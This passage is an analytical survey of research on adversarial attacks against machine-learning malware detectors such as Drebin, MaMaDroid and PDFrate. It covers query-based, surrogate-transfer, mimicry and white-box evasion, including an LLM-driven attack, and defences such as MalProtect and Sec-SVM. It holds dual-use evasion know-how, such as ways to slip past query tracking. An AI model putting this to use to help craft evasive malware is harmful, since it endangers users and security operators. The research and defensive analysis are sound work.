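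The near-perfect result partly reflects how fragile these detectors are, since random choice beat one version of MaMaDroid 93 percent of the time in He and colleagues' experiment. But the search also mattered, because inserting calls at random performed worst of the methods Li and colleagues compared. Their attack only adds calls between functions, which is much weaker than adding whole components from other apps, so the calls have to be chosen more carefully.

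They also ran an earlier attack with and without access to scores, and it did better with them. But their own label-only method beat the earlier attack with scores by four points when both were allowed the same amount of change, so a better method can make up for the lack of scores.

Whether this attacker has zero knowledge again depends on the definition. He and colleagues class the attack as "limited knowledge". The one fact the attacker starts with is very useful, because it lets the attacker rule out every change that does not alter the call graph. It also limits the attack to one family of detectors. Drebin does not record which function calls which, so there is little reason to expect the method to work against it.

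McFadden and colleagues tested label-only attacks much more recently, using a dataset of 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024. They attacked seven types of detector, each with three feature sets, and limited the attacker to 20 queries. The attacker trains a surrogate on apps that the target was not trained on, then practises on it using reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards. This produces a policy, a general rule for choosing the next change and deciding when a query is worth making. The attacker can apply the policy to new apps and other detectors without starting again.

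They gave every attack the same set of possible changes and restricted each one to labels. He and colleagues' method normally uses the target's scores, so here it used the surrogate's. The first four rows of the table cover targets with the same design and features as the surrogate. The last row averages over all 1,764 pairings of surrogate and target, most of which differ in design, features or training period.

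| Target | Learned policy | He and colleagues' method | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 99.1% | 73.5% | 74.2% |
| Random forest | 93.3% | 72.1% | 70.7% |
| DRMD | 90.2% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| All seven types, matched surrogate | 96.6% | 61.5% | 62.6% |
| All pairings | 78.8% | 61.5% | 59.4% |

Without the target's scores, He and colleagues' method does about as well as random choice. This is good evidence that the scores provided most of its advantage in 2023, although the unfamiliar set of changes may also have hurt its performance.

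Against DRMD, a detector that itself uses reinforcement learning, random choice succeeded on only 17 percent of apps, while the learned policy succeeded on 90 percent. A low random success rate therefore does not show that a detector can withstand a learned attack, although a high one is a sign of fragility.

The attacker in McFadden and colleagues' tests does not strictly have zero knowledge, because the attacker needs labelled apps to train the surrogate and, in the matched tests, also knows the target's features and learning algorithm. The average over all pairings is closer to zero knowledge, since the surrogate often differs from the target in both. The figures also come only from malware that every classifier had caught, and McFadden and colleagues calculated the effect of each change on the feature vector rather than building and running every altered app. That difference could matter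 a good deal. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) re-tested He and colleagues' method against Drebin with 40 queries. The method succeeded on 84 percent of older apps but 31 percent of newer ones, and only 56 percent of a sample of its altered apps kept their behaviour.

### The cost of queries

He et al. report that most successful attacks on Drebin needed about 15 queries or fewer and finished within roughly 500 seconds. They took about three months to design the method, but someone reusing it would only need to update it occasionally, which they estimate would take about a week. Charging for submissions or limiting their number makes attacks harder, but the results at 10 queries show that a limit has to be very tight to stop them.

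The greater drawback of querying a detector may be the risk of exposure. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) presents a defence for classifiers in general. Ordinary defences judge each input separately, but a stateful defence also compares it with earlier queries to see whether the sequence looks like somebody building an attack. The paper also introduces "query blinding", a type of attack designed to get past such defences.

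### Query tracking for malware detectors

Rashid and Such (2023), in *MalProtect*, built the first stateful defence specifically for malware detectors. It stores the latest 10,000 queries from all users together, because an attacker could spread an attack over many accounts. One of its indicators compares a new query with the most similar one in the history:

S = (d_avg − d_min) / d_avg

Here d_min is the number of features in which the new query differs from the most similar earlier query, and d_avg is the average number of features in which apps in the training data differ. If apps typically differ in 50 features and the new query differs from an earlier one in five, the score is 0.9, which is suspicious.

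Similarity alone works poorly for malware, since an attacker can add many features between one query and the next. MalProtect therefore also checks how many features two queries share, whether an app has an unusual number of features, and how well an autoencoder can reconstruct its feature vector. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, which it does poorly for inputs unlike its training data. A small model combines the indicators. If it detects an attack, the system returns "malicious", so the attacker may not notice any change.

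Rashid and Such tested MalProtect on two Android datasets and one Windows dataset, with attackers who saw only labels. Without query tracking, the attacks evaded detection more than 70 percent of the time on average. With three earlier stateful defences from other fields, the evasion rate was still above 60 percent in most cases. With MalProtect, it peaked at about 18 percent, or about 20 percent for attackers who also had the training data. MalProtect typically detected an attack after two to seven queries, depending on the dataset, and its false-positive rate stayed close to that of the unprotected detector.

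MalProtect was also tested against an attacker who knew exactly how it worked. This attacker made smaller changes and removed some features between queries, so that the sequence of queries would look more normal. These tactics didn't help much, probably because removing features also undid some of the changes that made the app look benign. The result is encouraging, but MalProtect's designers devised this attack themselves, and a different strategy might do better.

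The tests have other weaknesses. They altered feature vectors without building any apps. They also used equal numbers of benign and malicious apps, whereas most apps would be benign in practice, and their Android apps are now old.

The history also has a limited size, so old queries eventually drop out of it. If it held 10,000 queries, a service that received 10,000 submissions an hour would drop each one after an hour. Rashid and Such recognise that a patient attacker might exploit this, but they consider it impractical because the attacker would need to know the size of the history. Enlarging the history slows the detector down. With 10,000 stored queries, checking an Android app took 0.4 to 0.6 seconds at worst. The time grows in proportion to the history, so a million queries would take 40 to 60 seconds on the same equipment. A faster processor roughly halved the time in some cases. The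 model that combines the indicators may also need regular updates as apps change.

Every stateful defence must balance missed attacks against false alarms. For example, a developer who submits successive versions of a harmless app produces a series of similar queries, much like an attacker's. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues analysed this trade-off mathematically in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) and derived upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of similarity-based defences. Their analysis concerns classifiers in general, but the problem is particularly serious for malware detectors, whose operators tolerate few false alarms.

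*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) argues that defences based only on similarity remain vulnerable to attackers who probe and adapt to them. It proposes also tracking how the classifier's scores change over a series of queries. An operator could presumably do this even if users see only labels, because the scores are still available inside the system. The reported false-positive rate is 0.06 for sequences of queries, not single apps, but this would still mean many false alarms for a busy service.

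Query tracking does not stop an attacker who has a copy of the detector, and it may also miss very short attacks. McFadden and colleagues' learned policy used an average of 7.4 queries per app, and only 3.6 when the surrogate matched the target, while MalProtect needed about five queries to detect an attack on its newer Android dataset.

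## Attacks with partial knowledge

Query tracking catches only attackers who send queries. An attacker with partial knowledge can work offline instead. They collect substitutes for the parts of the detector they lack, alter the app until it gets past the substitutes, and release only the finished version. The operator then sees a single submission. But the attacker gets no warning if the substitutes are poor, so success depends on which parts are missing and how well the attacker can replace them.

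### Mimicry

The mimicry attacker of Demontis and colleagues compares how often each feature appears in malware and in benign apps. The attacker adds features that are much more common in benign apps and removes those that are much more common in malware, if the app still works without them. The attacker starts with the largest differences in frequency and makes at most a fixed number of changes.

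Another version copies one benign file instead of the average. A real file's features are consistent with one another, whereas a list of frequencies treats each feature separately. Šrndić and Laskov (2014), in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, used this version against a detector of malicious PDF files. They changed as many features of the malicious file as they could to match a benign one. They did this with 30 benign files for each malicious one, then kept the result that scored lowest on a detector they had trained themselves.

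Demontis and colleagues tested mimicry on feature vectors. It lowered Drebin's detection rate less than attacks guided by a trained model did.

After many changes, though, the altered malware had vectors very similar to those of benign apps, more so than when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector and aimed for its largest weights. This matters because a detector sees an app only through its vector. If altered malware and benign apps had exactly the same distribution of vectors, any detector would flag the same share of both:

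P(flagged | altered malware) = P(flagged | benign)

The detection rate would then equal the false-positive rate, so a detector with a 1 percent false-positive rate would catch 1 percent of the malware. No learning algorithm could do better with the same vectors, so Demontis and colleagues attribute this weakness to the features rather than the learning algorithm.

Their evidence for the similarity is a little weaker than the equation requires, because they compared the average share of features present in each of Drebin's eight sets. Two groups of apps can match on those averages but differ in which features occur together. They also doubt that an attacker could make so many changes to a real app without breaking it or leaving obvious traces.

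*More Is Never Less* (2026) keeps Drebin's features but changes how the detector represents them. Its approach is monotone, so adding something to an app can never lower the score, and mimicry by addition alone cannot work against it. However, no feature can count in an app's favour, which might cause more false alarms.

### Surrogate models and transfer

An attacker who also knows the learning algorithm, or can guess a similar one, can train a surrogate detector on the substitute apps and alter the malware until the surrogate labels it benign. The attack transfers if the real detector then labels it benign too. Šrndić and Laskov expect attacks to transfer often, because different learning methods tend to learn the same statistical patterns from similar data.

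For two linear detectors with the same features, the condition for transfer is simple. Suppose the attacker changes the app's vector by Δ. The surrogate's score changes by ŵ·Δ and the real score by w·Δ, so the attack transfers when

w·Δ < −f(x)

where f(x) is the real score before the attack. Only the features that the attacker changes appear in w·Δ. The surrogate can therefore be wrong about everything else, and can even be a bad detector, without spoiling the attack. In one of Šrndić and Laskov's tests, the surrogate classified only 61 percent of the real detector's training files correctly. Alterations designed against it still cut the median score on the real detector from about 100 percent to 34 percent.

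Demontis and colleagues gave their limited-knowledge attacker a much better surrogate. They drew 60,000 apps at random from the Drebin collection, trained the detector on half of them and gave the attacker the other half, then repeated the experiment ten times with new draws. The limited-knowledge attack was more effective than mimicry, and they concede that even their proposed hardened version of Drebin performs unsatisfactorily against it.

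The set-up favours the attacker. The two sets of 30,000 apps come from the same markets and years, have labels from the same scanners, and probably share most of their malware families. Two support vector machines trained on such similar data should learn similar weights, so this attacker has nearly full knowledge. A real attacker would have to find apps elsewhere and could not be sure how closely they resembled the training data.

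### Experiments that vary what the attacker knows

Three studies withheld parts of the detector from the attacker and measured the effect.

Šrndić and Laskov attacked PDFrate, a public online service that used a random forest and returned a score for each file. They altered 100 real malicious PDFs and used a separate analysis service to check that the files were still malicious. All their attackers knew the features, and some also had the training data, the algorithm or both.

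Abaid, Kaafar and Jha (2017), in *Quantifying the Impact of Adversarial Evasion Attacks*, covered all eight combinations of the attacker knowing or not knowing the training data, features and algorithm. They rebuilt Drebin and attacked it with 1,010 malicious apps that it had detected, so detection started at 100 percent. They edited feature vectors, except in one demonstration with a real app.

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, introduced the FAIL scheme and varied its four parts separately: features, algorithm, training data and leverage (which features the attacker can change). They tested an evasion attack on a neural network that recognises handwritten digits and two poisoning attacks, one on a network that recognises objects in photographs and one on Drebin, where the attacker wanted the detector to pass a particular piece of malware. Poisoning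 the photograph network succeeded 70 percent of the time with full knowledge and 62 to 78 percent of the time with partial knowledge, whatever the attacker lacked. The table shows the success rates for the other two attacks.

| What the attacker lacked | Evasion, digits | Poisoning, Drebin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 50% |
| Some of the features | 3–7% | 3–12% |
| The exact algorithm or its settings | 10–20% | 33–35% |
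| Some or all of the training data | 18–19% | 21–29% |
| Control over some features | 4–80% | 32% |

Missing features hurt the attacker most in both columns. The evidence is stronger for Drebin, where each figure comes from 1,717 attacks. Each digit experiment had only 100 attacks, so the difference between 7 percent with missing features and 10 percent with the wrong network could easily be due to chance. The digit attack also had to produce one particular wrong digit, which is harder than getting any wrong answer, while a malware author needs only the label "benign". This difficulty may explain why every kind of missing knowledge hurt the digit attack so badly.

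### What the feature set is worth

In Šrndić and Laskov's experiment, attackers who knew the features needed little else to lower PDFrate's scores. PDFrate used 202 features, of which public documents described 135 and the attackers could change 68. With only this knowledge and substitute data, mimicry lowered the median score to 42 percent. Adding the real training data and algorithm lowered it to 28 percent. Šrndić and Laskov conclude that feature knowledge matters most, but all their attackers had it, so the experiment cannot show how much worse an attacker would do without it.

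Abaid and colleagues tested attackers who did not know the feature set. One who had the training data cut Drebin's detection rate to 0 percent, and one who knew none of the three components cut it to 12 percent. These results seem to contradict those of Suciu and colleagues. They also differ greatly from those of Demontis and colleagues, whose obfuscated malware never brought detection below 90 percent.

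One explanation is that the attackers guessed the features well. Abaid and colleagues had them build a substitute feature set from permissions and API calls, both of which Drebin uses, and say they could not find a completely different set because Drebin already extracts so much. The attacker they call "completely blind" also had 1,788 malicious apps from the Drebin collection, though none from the detector's training set, so the name is misleading.

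The experiments also differ in when the attacker stops. Split a linear detector's score into the part that comes from features the attacker knows (K) and the part from unknown features (U):

f(x) = w_K·x_K + w_U·x_U + b

Suppose the known features of a malicious app contribute 1.5 to its score, the unknown ones contribute 2, and *b* is zero. Even a surrogate with the correct weight for every known feature would give the app 1.5 instead of 3.5. An attacker who makes changes worth −2 sees the surrogate's score fall to −0.5 and stops, but the real score is still 1.5. Changes worth −4 would have brought the real score down to −0.5.

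Missing features therefore do the most harm to an attacker who stops as soon as the surrogate outputs "benign". In the poisoning experiment on Drebin, attackers who knew a fifth of the features appeared to succeed 79 percent of the time on their own surrogate but actually succeeded 3 percent of the time. Abaid and colleagues instead tried increasing numbers of changes and reported the lowest detection rate they reached. In some of their attacks, detection rose again after further changes, so an attacker with no feedback would not know where to stop, and the 12 percent figure is that attacker's best case.

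Suciu and colleagues suggest keeping features secret as a defence, and note that security companies already mix published features with undisclosed ones. Google's rating of developers by their other apps is one signal that an attacker cannot read from the APK. Abaid and colleagues suggest regularly retraining on different random subsets of the features, so that the attacker doesn't know which are in use. Both ideas look sensible against an offline attacker, but they offer less protection against one who can query the detector, because He and colleagues were able to find out from scores alone which types of feature mattered.

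### What similar training data is worth

In most of these experiments, knowing the training data helped the attacker less than knowing the features. In Abaid and colleagues' tests, an attacker who knew Drebin's features but had only substitute data also reduced detection to 0 percent, as long as they could both add and remove features. The gap appeared when the attacker could only remove features. Knowing the training data but not the features then reduced detection to 55 percent, while knowing the features but not the data reduced it to below 30 percent.

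An attacker can also use the real training data to predict whether an attack will work. Šrndić and Laskov built two copies of PDFrate with the correct algorithm, one trained on substitute files and one on the real training files. They designed mimicry attacks with each copy, then compared the copy's median score for those attacks with PDFrate's.

| Copy trained on | Score on the copy | Score on PDFrate |
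|---|---|---|
| Substitute files | 18% | 37% |
| Real training files | 29% | 28% |

The copy overestimated the attack's effectiveness by about a factor of two with substitute files, but its forecast was almost exact with the real files, even though it lacked a third of PDFrate's features. Such an accurate forecast would be valuable to an attacker who wants to submit only one version of an app.

The quality of substitute data matters too, and these studies differ greatly in how they obtained it. Šrndić and Laskov collected theirs independently, using malicious PDFs that people had uploaded to VirusTotal and benign ones from web searches. Abaid and colleagues collected new benign apps from Google Play but took all their substitute malware from the Drebin collection. Their evidence that an attacker can do without the training data is therefore weaker than it appears, at least for malware that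 is newer than the attacker's sample or from different families.

### What the learning algorithm is worth

Abaid and colleagues found that knowing the exact algorithm made little difference as long as the attacker used a similar kind. Attackers who used logistic regression, another linear method, did about as well against Drebin as those who used the correct support vector machine. The attack was much less effective when the attacker trained a random forest instead.

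Choosing a similar one may be harder than the experiment suggests. Abaid and colleagues picked logistic regression after comparing several algorithms on the original Drebin data, because its accuracy was closest to Drebin's. An attacker without that data could not make the same comparison. (Someone who has read about Android malware detection might well try a linear model first anyway.)

Suciu and colleagues found a larger effect. Their poisoning attacker on Drebin succeeded 50 percent of the time with full knowledge and 33 to 35 percent with a different training procedure or different settings. On the digits, attacks built with a surrogate network that had one layer fewer worked 99 percent of the time on the surrogate but only 10 percent on the target. The algorithm can therefore matter for neural networks, but the digit result is weak evidence about Drebin, where the attacker has to estimate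 only one weight per feature.

The choice of algorithm also affects how hard a detector is to attack, whether or not the attacker knows which one it uses. Abaid and colleagues rebuilt Drebin with a random forest and found that its detection rate barely fell when the attacker did not know the features. They recommend considering such a replacement, but it isn't much of an improvement, because the random forest missed at least half the malware before anyone altered it. It caught only 4 percent when trained on the Drebin collection and 50 percent when trained on equal numbers of malicious and benign apps, while the linear version caught 92 percent.

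### When transfer fails

*On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (2024) points out that most studies of transfer give the surrogate and the target the same features. It tested three malware detectors with different feature spaces and found relatively little transfer between them, which it attributes largely to the difference in features.

Choosing which permissions to add may help an attacker evade Drebin, but it won't help against MaMaDroid, which ignores the manifest. Additions also leave the original malicious code in place. The 2024 paper notes that a detector that compares files by overall similarity or reads their raw bytes is likely to recognise that code even when it is surrounded by benign material.

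Sharing features does not guarantee that an attack will transfer either. *Measuring Vulnerabilities of Malware Detectors with Explainability-Guided Evasion Attacks* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) assumes an attacker who has full knowledge of one detector and uses it to attack others. The attacker knows nothing about the targets' training data or design, but in the main transfer tests knows how the targets extract features.

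The attack uses SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a model's output. For each feature, Sun and colleagues multiply the range of its SHAP values by the number of apps in which it pushes the output towards "malicious" more than average. They then choose the 75 features with the highest products among those an attacker can change. They rebuild real APKs with these changes, adding code only where it would never run, and argue that the apps therefore keep their original behaviour.

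They tried this with a support vector machine, a random forest and LightGBM, which combines many decision trees trained one after another. All three used Drebin's features. The support vector machine detected none of the altered apps, whichever model they were designed against. Apps designed against LightGBM or the random forest transferred well, with detection rates between 0 and 46 percent. But the random forest still detected 84 percent of the apps designed against the support vector machine.

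Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by feature overlap, since attacks transferred better when the two models gave high values to the same features. The one exception involved the random forest, where the attacker couldn't change 26 of the 75 top features. This fits the condition for linear models, in which transfer depends only on the target's weights for the changed features.

Although the attacker in this experiment is supposed to know nothing about the target's training data, Sun and colleagues trained the surrogate and the target on the same balanced set of 11,120 apps. In effect, the experiment measures how much attack success falls when only the surrogate's algorithm is wrong. In McFadden and colleagues' much larger test, the surrogate could also differ in features and training period. That test gives a better idea of the combined effect, which was a drop of about 18 points in attack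 success.

Sun and colleagues also submitted the altered apps to 60 commercial scanners, about which the attacker knew nothing. On average, 56 percent of the scanners flagged the original malware and 39 percent flagged the altered versions. When the researchers instead chose the 75 features by frequency, much as a mimicry attacker would, 46 percent of the scanners flagged the altered apps. Some of the drop from 56 percent may come from rebuilding the apps, since many scanners look for known files or patterns. The researchers rebuilt both altered sets, so the small seven-point gap between them better measures what the model's explanations added.

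*DMLDroid* (2025) reports that attacks transfer well between Android detectors when the attacker knows only the type of features and can query the target for labels. It trains a neural network to generate the alterations. It also ran each altered app in an emulator and compared its behaviour logs with those of the original, which is a more direct check than Sun and colleagues' argument that their alterations preserve behaviour by design.

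### A language model as the surrogate

All the attackers described so far had to collect labelled apps. *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (Lan and Nait-Abdesselam, 2025) replaces the trained surrogate with a general-purpose language model. The attacker knows that the detector uses Drebin's features and how its developers trained it, but doesn't know the training data, the type of model or its parameters.

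The attack uses two language models. The first adds one feature at a time to the malware's feature list and never removes an original one. The second classifies the list as malicious or benign and explains why, without any information about the changes. The first model uses this explanation to choose its next addition or to replace the last one. This continues until the second model labels the list benign or the attempts run out. Both models can use passages from Android's public developer documentation.

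The documentation raised the share of malware that Gemini 2.0 Flash detected in a test set from 81 to 98 percent, and cut the share of benign apps it wrongly flagged from 14 to 2 percent. With the documentation, it performed about as well as the detectors that Lan and Nait-Abdesselam had trained on 32,000 apps. A model this accurate is a plausible surrogate, even though the attacker never trained it for the task.

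With Gemini in both roles, the attack succeeded against each of three detectors (a support vector machine, a set of boosted decision trees and a neural network) on about 97 percent of the malware that the detector had originally caught. The weakest combination of language models succeeded on 86 to 91 percent. The attack took an average of 2.6 to 4.4 attempts, depending on the combination. These attempts were exchanges between the two language models, so tracking queries to the detector would not have revealed them.

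The experiment ran entirely offline on feature vectors, and Lan and Nait-Abdesselam do not report building any altered apps. A list with three extra features may be easier to turn into a working app than one with 75, but each addition could still change other features. How much the language models contributed is also unclear. Two earlier attacks succeeded on 80 to 85 percent and 91 to 93 percent of the same malware, but the comparison does not include random additions, which worked well against Drebin in He and colleagues' tests.

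If the result holds for real apps, keeping the training data secret is less useful. The attacker still needs to know the features, but can use a general-purpose model and public documentation in place of the rest.

Lan and Nait-Abdesselam also tried to defend the detectors by adding 200 altered examples, labelled as malicious, to the training data and retraining. This lowered the success rate of the attack that had produced the examples by more than 30 percentage points on average, but the attack still worked on roughly half to two-thirds of the malware. Šrndić and Laskov had tried similar retraining for PDF malware and found that it worked when the defender anticipated the exact attack, but that detection accuracy fell below 10 percent against a different one.

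## Attacks with full knowledge of the detector

A white-box attacker has the trained detector itself, so they need no surrogate. They can run it on their own computer, check every altered version of the app without querying the operator, and stop as soon as the label changes to "benign". They can also use the model to work out which change would help most.

### What the weights and gradients add

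In a linear detector, adding feature *k* changes the score by its weight, wₖ, and removing it changes the score by −wₖ. The perfect-knowledge attack of Demontis and colleagues therefore ranks the features by the size of their weights and works down the list, making every change that lowers the score and that the experiment allows. If each change affects only one feature, no other set of the same number of allowed changes can lower the score more.

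A neural network has no fixed weight for each feature, because the effect of one feature depends on the others. The nearest equivalent is the gradient ∇f(x), a list of slopes that gives, for each feature, how steeply the score rises or falls as that feature increases from its present value. For a small change,

f(x′) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(x′ − x)

For a linear detector, the gradient is *w* for every app, so it predicts the effect of a change on the score exactly. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), which studies why gradient-based attacks go wrong, repeated the white-box attack on Drebin and found no failures, because a constant gradient always points the search in the right direction. A neural network's gradient is accurate only close to *x*, but a feature like Drebin's jumps from 0 to 1. The attacker therefore makes a few changes, recalculates the gradient for the altered app and repeats.

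The gradient saves the attacker a great deal of work because one calculation covers every feature. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* describes an attack that inserts harmless filler instructions into a program, each of which can take one of 256 values. Without the gradient, an attacker has to run the detector 256 times per instruction to find the best value.

Gradients don't help an attacker against decision trees. A tree's output changes only when a feature crosses one of its thresholds, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. *CARE* (2024), a framework for testing security classifiers, found that gradient-based attacks could not defeat tree models but that gradient-free attacks broke them easily.

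Having a copy of the model still helps against tree-based models, because the attacker can try each available change on the copy and keep the best one. The white-box attack in *More Is Never Less* does this repeatedly, each time choosing the change that lowers the model's score most. Against a random forest, it succeeded on all the malware the forest had detected before the attack.

### The perfect-knowledge test on Drebin

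Demontis and colleagues ran their attack on Drebin and on Sec-SVM, a hardened version they designed. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, Drebin's detection rate fell to 60 percent after two feature changes per app. It took fifteen changes to lower Sec-SVM's rate to the same level.

The paper describes this as an improvement of about ten times, though fifteen divided by two is 7.5. The exact ratio matters little because it comes from one point on two curves, and rounding alone could change it considerably when one count is as small as two.

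A more important limit is that the researchers simulated the changes on feature vectors and did not have to build apps that matched them. The attacker could add any feature, and in one version of the test could also remove features that come from the code.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* repeated the experiment but allowed only additions. Drebin still classified 58 percent of the attacked apps correctly after five additions and none after 25. Its accuracy fell more slowly than Demontis and colleagues found, perhaps because the attacker could not remove anything, although the data may also have differed.

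Bhusal and Rastogi halved a linear detector's accuracy with twelve changes in a white-box attack, but their result is harder to compare. Only 550 of their 12,550 apps were malicious, so even if every malicious app evaded the detector, accuracy on that mix would fall by only about four percentage points. The halved accuracy was presumably measured on a test set made up mostly of attacked malware.

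### Why smaller weights make the attack harder

Sec-SVM rests on a short piece of algebra. Suppose the attacker changes K features and turns *x* into *x*′. The score drops by

f(x) − f(x′) = w·(x − x′)

Each changed feature contributes at most the absolute value of its weight, |wₖ|, to this drop. The attacker does best if the K changed features are those with the largest absolute weights, |w₍₁₎| ≥ |w₍₂₎| ≥ … ≥ |w₍K₎|. Dividing by K gives a limit on the drop per change:

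(f(x) − f(x′)) / K ≤ (|w₍₁₎| + … + |w₍K₎|) / K ≤ |w₍₁₎|

The middle expression is the mean of the K largest absolute weights, which cannot exceed the largest one. The defender can therefore limit the effect of any single change by keeping the largest weight small.

For the toy detector with features A to E, the two largest absolute weights are 2.5 and 2, so two changes can lower the score by at most 4.5. The attacker could actually lower it by only 3, because the malware needed the feature with weight 2.5. The limit ignores such restrictions, so it often overstates what an attacker can do.

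In the experiment on Drebin, the largest absolute weight was about 2.5 for the ordinary detector and 0.5 for Sec-SVM. If an app scores 3, the attacker needs at least two changes when each can lower the score by 2.5, but at least seven when each can lower it by only 0.5. Six would leave the score at zero, which still counts as malware.

Robustness depends on how large the biggest weights are compared with the total. Dividing every weight and the offset by five would reduce the largest weight from 2.5 to 0.5, but it would also reduce the app's score from 3 to 0.6, so two changes could still be enough to evade detection. Demontis and colleagues account for this in their derivation by assuming that the absolute weights add up to one. The largest possible drop per change then lies between 1/d, when all *d* features have equal weight, and 1, when a single feature has all the weight.

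Sec-SVM keeps the training formula of the ordinary support vector machine and adds a lower and an upper limit for each weight:

w_lower ≤ wₖ ≤ w_upper

The formula still penalises any malicious training app that scores below 1, so training cannot just shrink all the weights. The detector must use more features to reach that score without large weights.

The measured weights are much closer to equal in Sec-SVM than in Drebin, though they still differ. Among the features that the attack changed most often, the heaviest held about 0.25 percent of Drebin's total absolute weight and 0.04 percent of Sec-SVM's. An equal split over the experiment's 10,000 features would give each one 0.01 percent.

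An even spread of weights also makes knowing their exact values less useful to the attacker. If all weights had the same size, an attacker who knew only whether each feature pointed towards "malware" or "benign" would do as well as one who knew the exact weights, because ranking the features would bring no advantage.

Sec-SVM's limits were also tighter on the benign side than on the malicious side, so adding a benign-looking feature achieved less than removing a suspicious one. The perfect-knowledge attack on Sec-SVM therefore mostly removed features. This helps the defender because removing something from working malware is usually harder than adding to it.

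The same reasoning applies less directly to nonlinear detectors, which have no single list of weights to cap. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) uses gradients to estimate how much each feature contributes to the detector's verdict on a particular app, and compares the evenness of those contributions with the detector's robustness.

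### What the hardening costs

In the test by Demontis and colleagues, Sec-SVM detected slightly less malware than the ordinary detector when there was no attack. They chose its limits using the detection rate plus a measure of security, which they weighted at only 0.01 so that ordinary detection would not suffer much. They measured security with a simulated perfect-knowledge attack, so they tuned Sec-SVM against the same kind of attack they later used to judge it. This may make the result look somewhat better than it should.

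The researchers also tested a simpler alternative that averaged 50 support vector machines, each trained on a random half of the features and 80 percent of the training apps. Its largest weight was about 1, and it had the best detection rate without an attack, but its detection rate fell faster than Sec-SVM's under a perfect-knowledge attack. They also tried a version of Sec-SVM that used only manifest features, which their attacker could not remove. Without the code features, it detected much less malware even before anyone altered the apps, so the change was not worthwhile.

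The hardened model is also dense, meaning that many of its features have weights that matter. An ordinary support vector machine trained on Drebin's features gives most of them no weight. A dense model takes more space, and its verdicts are harder to explain. In Drebin, just five features added 3.55 to the average score for FakeInstaller malware. With a limit of 0.5 per feature, five features could add at most 2.5, so an explanation would have to list more of them.

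The trade-off looks worse on newer data. *More Is Never Less* trained Drebin and Sec-SVM on apps from 2021, updated them every month and tested them on apps up to the end of 2024. Sec-SVM's F-measure was 26.9 percent, compared with 30.5 percent for Drebin, and the white-box attack succeeded on all the malware that either detector had detected.

This is consistent with the earlier result. Limiting the weights only raises the number of changes needed, so a hardened linear detector still fails if the attacker can make enough of them. The attacker could insert up to 100 fragments of code from benign apps, each of which may add several features. The 2026 experiment also used weight limits of −0.5 and 0.5, chosen for accuracy, so it lacked the tighter limit on benign features that had made additions less useful in 2017.

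### When full knowledge gives an upper bound

Demontis and colleagues included perfect knowledge, however unlikely, as an upper bound on the damage. The argument is simple. A fully informed attacker can produce any altered app that a less informed one can produce. If *z*\* is the version with the lowest score among all those in Ω(z), the set of versions the attacker can make, then

f(Φ(z\*)) ≤ f(Φ(z′)) for every z′ in Ω(z)

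So if any version gets past the detector, *z*\* does too. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) and *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argue similarly that a white-box attacker on a neural network should never do worse than a black-box attacker, because the white-box attacker could always ignore the extra information and run a black-box attack.

The conclusion holds only if both attackers choose from the same Ω(z) and the white-box attacker finds *z*\* or something nearly as good. The attacker is guaranteed to find *z*\* by ranking the weights if the detector is linear and its features can change independently, but has no such guarantee with other detectors.

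*More Is Never Less* comes close to a fair comparison because its attackers differ mainly in what they know. They all insert code fragments from the same collection, up to 100 per app. An attacker who doesn't know the features picks fragments at random. One who knows the features also picks at random, but skips fragments that would change none of them. A third attacker knows the features and sees the detector's scores, and keeps a random fragment only if it lowers the score. The white-box attacker always takes the fragment that lowers the score most. The table gives attack success rates for six of the detectors, and the average over all thirteen that can be evaded by adding fragments.

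| Detector | Random, features unknown | Random, features known | Guided by scores | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 66.8% | 97.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | 68.5% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepDrebin (neural network) | 49.5% | 76.8% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Random forest | 78.7% | 92.6% | 91.8% | 100% |
| MalCertain | 82.6% | 96.3% | 81.7% | 95.7% |
| RAMDA | 12.2% | 15.3% | 36.5% | 64.4% |
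| Average of thirteen | 62.3% | 82.8% | 89.5% | 96.4% |

On average, attackers who know more succeed more often, as the upper-bound argument predicts. Knowing the features raises the success rate by about 20 points, partly because an attacker who doesn't know them wastes many of the 100 insertions on fragments with no effect. Having the trained model raises it by only seven points over what an attacker can achieve with scores.

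That gap is small largely because the attacker was allowed many changes. Attacks without full knowledge already succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time against several detectors, so full knowledge could add little. If the attacker could make only two or three changes, as in the 2017 test on Drebin, choosing the best ones would matter far more. The results for RAMDA, which combines a classifier with an autoencoder, suggest this too, because full knowledge nearly doubled the success rate against it.

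MalCertain is the exception, because the attacker who chose at random did slightly better against it than the one with full knowledge. The 0.6-point difference is within the variation between runs, so random choice may not be better, but full knowledge clearly brought no benefit. MalCertain uses a second classifier to re-examine apps that a neural network has classified as benign. A search that takes the best-looking step each time might get stuck between the two classifiers, but the paper does not test this explanation.

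A search that looks only one step ahead can fail when features work only in combination. Suppose a detector labels an app benign only if it contains two particular features, and adding just one has no effect. An attacker using this search sees no gain from adding either feature, and may use every allowed change on others. An attacker who adds features at random may happen to include both.

### White-box attacks that understate the danger

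The permitted changes often differ more than in that comparison. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, attacked a detector that converts Windows programs into images before classifying them. Their white-box attacker knew the whole model and could change every pixel slightly. Their black-box attacker saw only the model's scores and had to alter the program itself, inserting harmless instructions around existing function calls so that it would still run.

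The white-box attack succeeded every time against the unprotected detector, and the black-box attack succeeded about 13 percent of the time. The gap reflects both the white-box attacker's full knowledge and its much greater freedom to make changes, since it edited an image that may not correspond to any working program.

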